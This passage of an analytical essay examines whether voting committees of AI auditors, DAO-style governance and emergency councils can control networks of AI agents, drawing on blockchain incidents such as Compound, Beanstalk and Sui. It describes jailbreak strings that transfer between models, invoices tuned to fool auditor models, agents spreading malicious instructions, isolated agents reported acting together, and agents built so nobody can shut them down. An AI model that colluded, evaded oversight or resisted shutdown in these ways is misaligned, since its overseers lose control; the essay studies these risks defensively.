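Some auditors seem likely to run the same models. Huang and colleagues' examples include versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small public models, and operators who want to keep costs down may well choose the same few. The paper also cites evidence that language models acting as judges prefer longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own model family. Copies of a model would share those biases. Huang and colleagues discuss correlated errors outside the main proof.

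The assumption that automated auditors are never hostile is harder to defend. Whoever runs an auditor can replace its model or change its instructions. A fraudster without that access could download the same public model, test hundreds of versions of an invoice on it in private and submit one that passes. Every auditor running that model would then probably approve the invoice, whatever the model's average error rate. The 5% figure doesn't account for such attacks, because it is for standard reasoning tasks in which nobody is trying to fool the model.

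The payment scheme could make the overlap worse. TRUST rewards human auditors for matching the consensus and may penalise them for disagreeing. If the network paid language-model auditors the same way, an operator's safest choice would be to run the model that most other operators run.

One of the paper's calculations also looks wrong. Huang and colleagues say that a committee of five human experts, each with a 30% error rate and a 10% chance of being hostile, reaches the correct result 84.7% of the time. An expert votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the paper's formula requires at least four correct votes out of five, which gives 39%.

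### Why robot swarms have it easier

Robotics researchers have more encouraging results. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (2020), Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and Marco Dorigo simulated robots that pooled their sensor readings through smart contracts, and found that the swarm could reach consensus despite faulty and hostile members. Alexandre Pacheco's doctoral thesis covers tests in which robots, some of them faulty, used a blockchain to agree on sensor readings.

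These swarms come much closer to meeting the condition of independent failure. Each robot drives over different tiles with its own sensor, so a dirty lens on one doesn't affect the others. The readings are numbers, which ordinary software can average after removing outliers, and the experimenters know the true share of white tiles. Seven language models that read the same invoice share a single input, much like seven programs processing one robot's camera feed.

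One agent's message can change how another language model interprets everything that follows, whereas a robot that reports a false number doesn't make other robots' sensors misread the floor. A bug in shared software would still affect all the robots.

Aryo Jamshidpey and colleagues compared control structures more directly in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in Multi-Robot Sweep Coverage* (2024). Groups of ground robots had to cover an area under five kinds of control, ranging from random walks to central and predetermined plans, with a self-organising hierarchy in between. The researchers measured how completely, evenly and quickly the robots covered the ground, and repeated the task with up to 16 robots and with up to 75% of them failing. Because the study tested breakdowns rather than lies, it can't show how committees of language models would cope with attackers. Unlike the planned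 AgentCity experiment, though, it includes centrally controlled groups doing the same job.

### Different models, owners and kinds of validator

Advocates of consensus can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a sensible network would use models from several companies, run by different owners, instead of seven copies of one model. It would also include validators that aren't AI.

How much a network gains from using different models depends on how similar their mistakes are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate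 models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A network that uses the best model from each of four companies may therefore have less variety than it appears to.

Jo and Park's published example illustrates the problem on a small scale. Their eight honest evaluators were models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. One worker answered the sample question incorrectly and another answered it correctly. Six of the eight evaluators gave the wrong answer the higher score, perhaps because its explanation was more convincing, and the other two scored the pair equally. Another correct answer won overall, but if the evaluators had been choosing only between those two, they would have picked the wrong one with no votes against it.

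Attacks can also carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Companies have changed their defences since then, so the success rates are out of date, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

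Some evidence also favours diversity. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which different models answer a question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. Models with a better record have more influence. The network scored 85.90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while a simple majority vote of the same models scored 68.69%. Misleading text in the prompts reduced the network's accuracy by 0.12%, compared with 6.20% for a single model.

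The researchers work for the company behind the network, so independent tests would be welcome. Still, the majority vote did far worse than the other voting method with the same mixture of models, which suggests that diversity needs a good method of combining the answers. The prompt test also differs from an attack by the voters themselves. Larin and colleagues make each newcomer complete test tasks to discourage anyone from joining under many names, but completing them is evidence that a node is competent, not that it has a separate owner.

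Splitting validators among separate owners protects a network from some threats that using different models doesn't address. If one company runs all seven validators, a single dishonest employee could alter all of them, whichever models they use. With seven owners, an attacker would have to bribe or hack at least three to exceed the limit of two faulty validators. But separate ownership does little against a misleading invoice that fools every owner's model.

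Voting offers little protection if the agents can influence one another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that one compromised agent can exploit the trust between peers to spread malicious instructions until the whole network is compromised. In August 2026 METR reported that hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had acted together. Validators therefore need separate instructions, memory and communication channels, and outsiders should test that separation.

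The clearest way to avoid these shared failures is to use validators that aren't language models. A program that adds up purchases or checks a signature doesn't follow instructions hidden in an invoice. TRUST assumes that ordinary programs will handle 60–70% of its checks without error.

Seven copies of a program have the same bugs, so their failures aren't independent. Writing several versions separately helps, but the versions still tend to fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Cases that are hard for one person or model tend to be hard for others too.

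Combining different kinds of check should still help, as long as an action has to pass all of them. Suppose a committee of language models wrongly approves 1% of harmful orders, and a simple program catches half of the ones the committee misses. Then 0.5% of harmful orders get through. If either check could approve an order alone, an attacker would choose the weaker one.

The program could compare the order for 900 boxes with last month's use and send any order more than three times that amount to a person. It would miss a fraudulent order for 100 boxes, which the language models might detect from the supplier's odd address. But no wording in the invoice could make the program accept 900 as a normal quantity.

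## Whether distributed control stays distributed and can act in an emergency

Splitting validators among separate owners protects a network only while the owners stay separate and keep voting. Networks of AI agents are too new to show whether their owners would, but DAOs and public blockchains have handled real money this way for years, and their votes are public. In a typical DAO, anyone can buy governance tokens, and people with more tokens have more votes.

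### Who votes in DAOs

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) lists five earlier studies that also found high concentration.

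Most token holders in DAOs don't vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), which reviews research on DAOs, puts turnout at 1–2% of eligible voters in the latest votes that researchers had analysed. In Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs, holders vote with less than 10% of tokens on average. The review also cites a study of 872 DAOs in which project insiders had enough votes to decide alone in about 66 (7.54%). In the rest, insiders need support from other holders, but they may not need much when turnout is this low.

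Registration rules account for some of the low turnout. Pahari and colleagues found that in the 36 DAOs that require voters to register, holders had registered an average of only 21% of eligible tokens. Many of the rest sit in accounts at exchanges and lending services, which usually don't register them. Allowing exchanges to vote would raise turnout but could concentrate voting power further. The exchange Binance registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Lido doesn't require registration, and Binance is its largest token holder. Pahari and colleagues believe Binance holds enough to guarantee the outcome of a vote there.

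Measures that protect a DAO can also concentrate power. Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy votes, use them and sell them straight away. Curve, a currency exchange run by a DAO, gives the most votes to people who lock their tokens for four years. Many holders don't want to wait that long, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and issues a substitute that holders can sell. The intermediary keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65% in the DAO Balancer.

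Delegation, in which holders assign their votes to someone more active, has mixed effects. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites research showing that it can increase concentration even when it raises turnout. Pahari and colleagues found little difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it. In 0x Protocol, which lets a holder divide votes among several delegates, delegation reduced concentration.

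The three manufacturers and their auditor could avoid much of this, because each would have one vote that it couldn't sell. But if two of the four hired the same contractor to run their validators, they would recreate Curve's problem, because that contractor would control two votes in a system that can tolerate only one dishonest validator.

### Concentration among validators

Many blockchains weight each validator's vote by its stake, which can include its customers' deposits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to measure decentralisation, describes two common measures. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one party has everything. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than a given share of the total:

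N(τ) = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > τ

Here s₁ is the largest party's share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. The threshold τ is usually a half, but in a Byzantine fault-tolerant network a third matters too, because validators with more than a third of the votes can block every decision. Suppose ten validators hold 20%, 15%, five shares of 10% and three shares of 5%. A majority takes at least four of them, but the two largest together hold 35%, which is enough to stop the network.

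*Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) compared several blockchains with between 57 and 239 validators each. Stake was distributed far more unequally on some chains than on others, with Gini coefficients from 0.35 to 0.8, and most chains had become slightly more concentrated since December 2023. On every chain, the squares of the validators' shares added up to 0.05 or less. No validator could therefore have held more than about 22% of the stake, and no two could have held more than 32% together, so at least three would have had to act together to block decisions. That is better than the DAO figures, though one owner can run several validators.

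Validators also cluster geographically. *GPoS* (2025) found that the top three countries held over 33% of the stake on every blockchain it studied. The governments of those countries might be able to block someone's transactions altogether by ordering local validators to reject them. Spreading validators widely to avoid this adds delay.

### Compound: nine days to fix a bug

Compound rewards its lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token that also gives its holders votes. On 29 September 2021 it carried out Proposal 62, which changed how it distributed these rewards. The proposal had passed by 729,781 votes to 0, but the new code contained a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens.

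People noticed within hours, but nobody had the power to stop the payments. Robert Leshner, whose company built Compound, explained in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) that any change had to go through a seven-day process of review, voting and a compulsory wait after approval. Compound had adopted the process so that nobody could rush malicious code through and Leshner's company would no longer be in charge.

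Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), the project's own account, reports that within hours a member submitted Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. The proposal won the vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collected rewards automatically. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without that side effect and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared.

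Leshner had put the worst case at 280,000 tokens, the amount in the faulty contract, but more tokens flowed into it from a reserve while everyone waited. By mid-October, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens and still held about 200,000, for a total of about 363,000. The Tally Newsletter, which covers decentralised governance, put the loss at about $60 million.

In Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, Leshner denied that decentralisation was to blame. The seven-day delay gave members time to replace the stopgap with a better repair. But the same process had failed to catch the bug, and it then prevented a quick response. The blockchain's speed had little to do with this, since the delay was a deliberate choice. In seven days, the manufacturers' 30 agents would take about nine million actions.

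### Beanstalk: an emergency route that helped the attacker

After Compound's loss, the Tally Newsletter suggested that DAOs could have a fast track for urgent proposals, with a shorter delay and a higher threshold. Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, had a similar rule. According to the security company Halborn, a two-thirds vote could put a proposal into effect after 24 hours without the standard process.

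An attacker used that route in April 2022. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds, waited out the 24 hours, and then took a flash loan, which has to be borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The loan included about $350 million in one currency. Depositing the borrowed money in Beanstalk gave the attacker enough votes to pass the proposal and empty the treasury. The attacker then repaid the loan.

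Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody stopped it, and once the final transaction began there was no time to respond. Beanstalk's developers then offered the attacker $1.8 million to return 90% of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

The two-thirds threshold failed because someone could meet it with money borrowed for a moment. Requiring voters to lock their tokens for a week would have blocked this attack, since a flash loan has to be repaid immediately. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten attackers had bought large numbers of votes on the open market. None of the DAOs in their own sample that require locking had suffered such an attack. Locking therefore works against bought votes, even though it helped intermediaries take control at Curve.

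### Sui: a freeze within hours

On 22 May 2025 an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, a currency exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus shut its main pools of money within 30 minutes of the start of the attack, according to its own timeline, as reported in The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The news site Coinlive puts the first alarm at 10:40 and the shutdown at 10:57, 17 minutes later.

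Within an hour and 20 minutes of the attack, Sui's validators began rejecting transactions from the attacker's accounts. Once validators with more than 33% of the stake were doing so, the attacker could no longer move the stolen money still on the blockchain, about $162 million. A third was enough because a payment needs approval from validators with about two-thirds of the stake.

Cetus calls this a vote, but Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* reports that the validators worked with the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, to update a settings file without a formal vote. Sui's software already included a list of blocked accounts. A commentator cited in Wu Blockchain's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* says that without this feature the response would have come too late, even though Sui had only 113 validators. If the validators had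 held equal stakes, 38 could have imposed the freeze, though fewer might have been enough with unequal stakes.

Returning the money took longer and required a formal vote. The Sui Foundation opened the vote on 27 May and left out its own stake. The proposed software upgrade would let a chosen account act as the attacker's accounts for two specified transactions only. The money would go to a wallet that needed four of six keys, with Cetus, the foundation and an auditor holding two each. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days, a week after the theft.

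| Response | Who acted | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound's repair | Token holders | 9 days after the bug took effect | About $60 million lost |
| Beanstalk | Nobody in time | 24 hours' notice, then one transaction | About $182 million lost |
| Cetus's shutdown | One company | Within 30 minutes of the start | About $223 million already taken |
| Sui's freeze | Validators with over a third of the stake | Began within 80 minutes of the attack | About $162 million frozen |
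| Sui's recovery vote | Validators with 90.9% of the stake | 7 days after the theft | The $162 million released for return |

### Small groups, narrow powers

The fastest responses came from one company and from a group of validators small enough to coordinate privately. The same ability lets them act against people who have done nothing wrong. For example, the software that Sui's validators used to freeze a thief's accounts could have frozen an honest trader's just as easily.

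Indexed Finance, another DAO, is a partial counter-example. Pahari and colleagues describe how it nearly lost treasury money because so few members were paying attention to a malicious proposal. A prominent member raised the alarm, and many voters rejected the proposal at the last minute. A large group can therefore act quickly when the harm hasn't started and it only has to vote no. But the members depended on one person to warn them, and at Beanstalk a day's notice achieved nothing. A handful of well-known cases can't show how often each outcome occurs.

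Many designers conclude that a network needs an emergency council, a small group that can act before a full vote. The Tally Newsletter cites Compound's competitor Aave, which had a partly centralised body for emergency changes. The main question is how to keep the council from becoming the single controller the network was meant to avoid.

One safeguard is to let the council stop actions but not initiate them. Beanstalk's fast track could move money, so anyone who captured it could take everything. If it could only have paused transactions, the attacker could have caused an outage but not stolen money. Sui's recovery upgrade did move money, but it limited that power to two named transactions.

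Another safeguard is to make a council's power expire without needing the council's cooperation. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, two DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample, elect seven-member councils for six months. At the end of the term, the old members have to hand over control of a shared wallet to the new ones manually. Some other DAOs automate the handover with a smart contract.

Voters may also want to remove a council early. Cardano, a large public blockchain, has a committee that checks whether certain proposals follow its constitution, and the limits on this committee would also suit an emergency council. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) explains that the interim committee had seven members, needed five to approve a proposal and served for about a year. Voters can dismiss the whole committee, but proposals that need its approval then have to wait for a new one.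 Cardano also puts approved changes into effect only at five-day intervals, which would be much too slow for stopping an agent.

The manufacturers could let any two of their four validators pause an agent for an hour, with three votes needed to extend the pause. The two couldn't spend money or change a rule. A mistaken pause would lose the agent 1,800 actions, a modest loss to accept for being able to stop a hijacked one. The firms would also need to limit repeat pauses, or two of them could keep a rival's agents paused by starting a new pause every hour.

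To work, a pause has to reach the machine that approves the action. Sui's validators could impose a freeze because every transaction passed through them. If the manufacturers' local engines approve most actions, validators can stop very few of them by withholding votes, and a pause spreads no faster than any other revocation.

### Control through the model provider

As a16z crypto pointed out, a model provider can change how agents behave without a vote, and even a well-designed council can't do much about this. If all 30 of the manufacturers' agents used one provider's model, a single overnight update could affect them all.

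Anthis and colleagues found some experimental evidence that the choice of model affects whose preferences prevail. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents represented invented members of the public and negotiated how to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The researchers randomly assigned one of five models to each agent and measured how close the final budget came to what that agent's persona wanted. Agents running Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents running any of the other four, while agents running Mistral Large had less. The differences were smaller when all the agents used models from Google's Gemini family.

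In each discussion, one agent rewrote the draft policy after every contribution, and this agent always ran on the same Gemini model. A network could choose its voters' models carefully and still let one provider influence every decision through the agent that writes the text.

A possible reply, which Hu and Rong (2026) argue for in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, is that an agent's behaviour depends less on its model than on its harness, the surrounding software that includes its instructions, tools and safeguards. Anthis and colleagues' results partly support this, because agents also gained influence when their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. The reply is fairly strong for actions, since a policy engine can still refuse the orders if an updated model starts ordering ten times too many boxes. It is weaker for votes, because when the vote is the model's opinion,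 the harness has no written rule to check it against.

The firms could instead run their own copy of an open model, which anyone can download. The provider could not control or change that copy remotely, but it also could not repair a fault or shut down an agent that is doing harm. Going further and running the copy on machines that nobody controls would raise the other objection specific to AI.

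### Agents that nobody can switch off

If a network can survive the loss of any one operator, an agent running on it may survive attempts to stop it for the same reason.

Hu and Rong separate two problems that this creates. In an accountability gap, nobody can find a person responsible for the agent. In an incapacitation gap, the responsible person is known but can't stop the agent. If an unknown agent cheated one of the manufacturers, an accountability gap would leave the firm with nobody to sue, while an incapacitation gap would mean that the agent kept operating even if the firm won its case.

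Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own digital currencies and pay for their own computing. An agent creates offspring when the market value of its currency passes a set level, and the experiment has produced five generations. The agents run inside sealed hardware, and Hu and Rong report that even the people who launched the agents can't inspect their workings, seize their money or shut them down.

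Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is an example of the incapacitation gap that doesn't involve AI. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, but its smart contracts kept running. However, Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through the service, because other companies stopped dealing with it. An agent that has to earn money to pay for computing might be more vulnerable to such pressure than a smart contract, which can stay on a blockchain at no cost to its creators. If customers and exchanges refused to deal with the agent, it could run out of money.

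Hu and Rong would build such refusals into the infrastructure. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum. Under ERC-8004, agents join a public registry, and an agent that stays out can't build a reputation or appear in searches. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract holds the payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work. Neither standard requires anyone to find or persuade the agent's owner, because a transaction that breaks the rules fails.

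These rules bind only the agents that use the system, and Hu and Rong expect some to move to blockchains with looser rules. The approach also gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the standards and makes the sealed hardware, so Hu and Rong want ways to challenge and revise the rules, including sunset clauses that make them expire. They acknowledge that both standards are drafts that few people use, and that the standards' effect on a determined agent is therefore unknown.

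A third reply is to keep a person liable for every agent, as AgentCity does by tracing each one to a human owner. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed something similar, the Algorithmic Corporation, a legal entity that AI systems operate and humans own. Either would close the accountability gap for agents that take part. Hu and Rong object that punishing an agent's owner wouldn't stop the agent if the owner can't control it, and that owners might take the blame for decisions they had no power to change.

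Leases could tie liability to control. Suppose the manufacturers accepted an outside agent only if a named owner had renewed its credential within the past day. An agent whose owner was in prison or had disappeared would soon lose access to the manufacturers' systems, even if its software kept running. It could still deal with anyone who didn't ask for a credential.

### What the public wants from rules for swarms

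Under all these replies, someone must still decide when a council may step in and who should be liable. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, explored whether AI representatives could help the public contribute to such decisions. In their 1,000 discussions of rules for AI swarms, agents representing simulated people agreed so quickly that the discussions ended at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. This is weak evidence of what real people would accept, particularly if a rule cost them money or slowed a service they used. The researchers switched to dividing budgets because that task produced more disagreement.

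The study's 746 real participants divided budgets on other AI safety topics and didn't consider rules for swarms. Each tried three methods and rated them out of 10. Taking part in the discussion themselves scored 7.6, sending an AI representative scored 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy scored 6.1.

AI representatives could help with the low turnout seen in DAOs, since an agent can attend every debate in its owner's place. But they might also bring back unequal influence in a new form. The simulated discussions favoured people whose agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated their preferences as numbers, and agents that spoke later also had more influence. People who learned to exploit these patterns could gain an advantage without buying votes. About 80% of the real participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.
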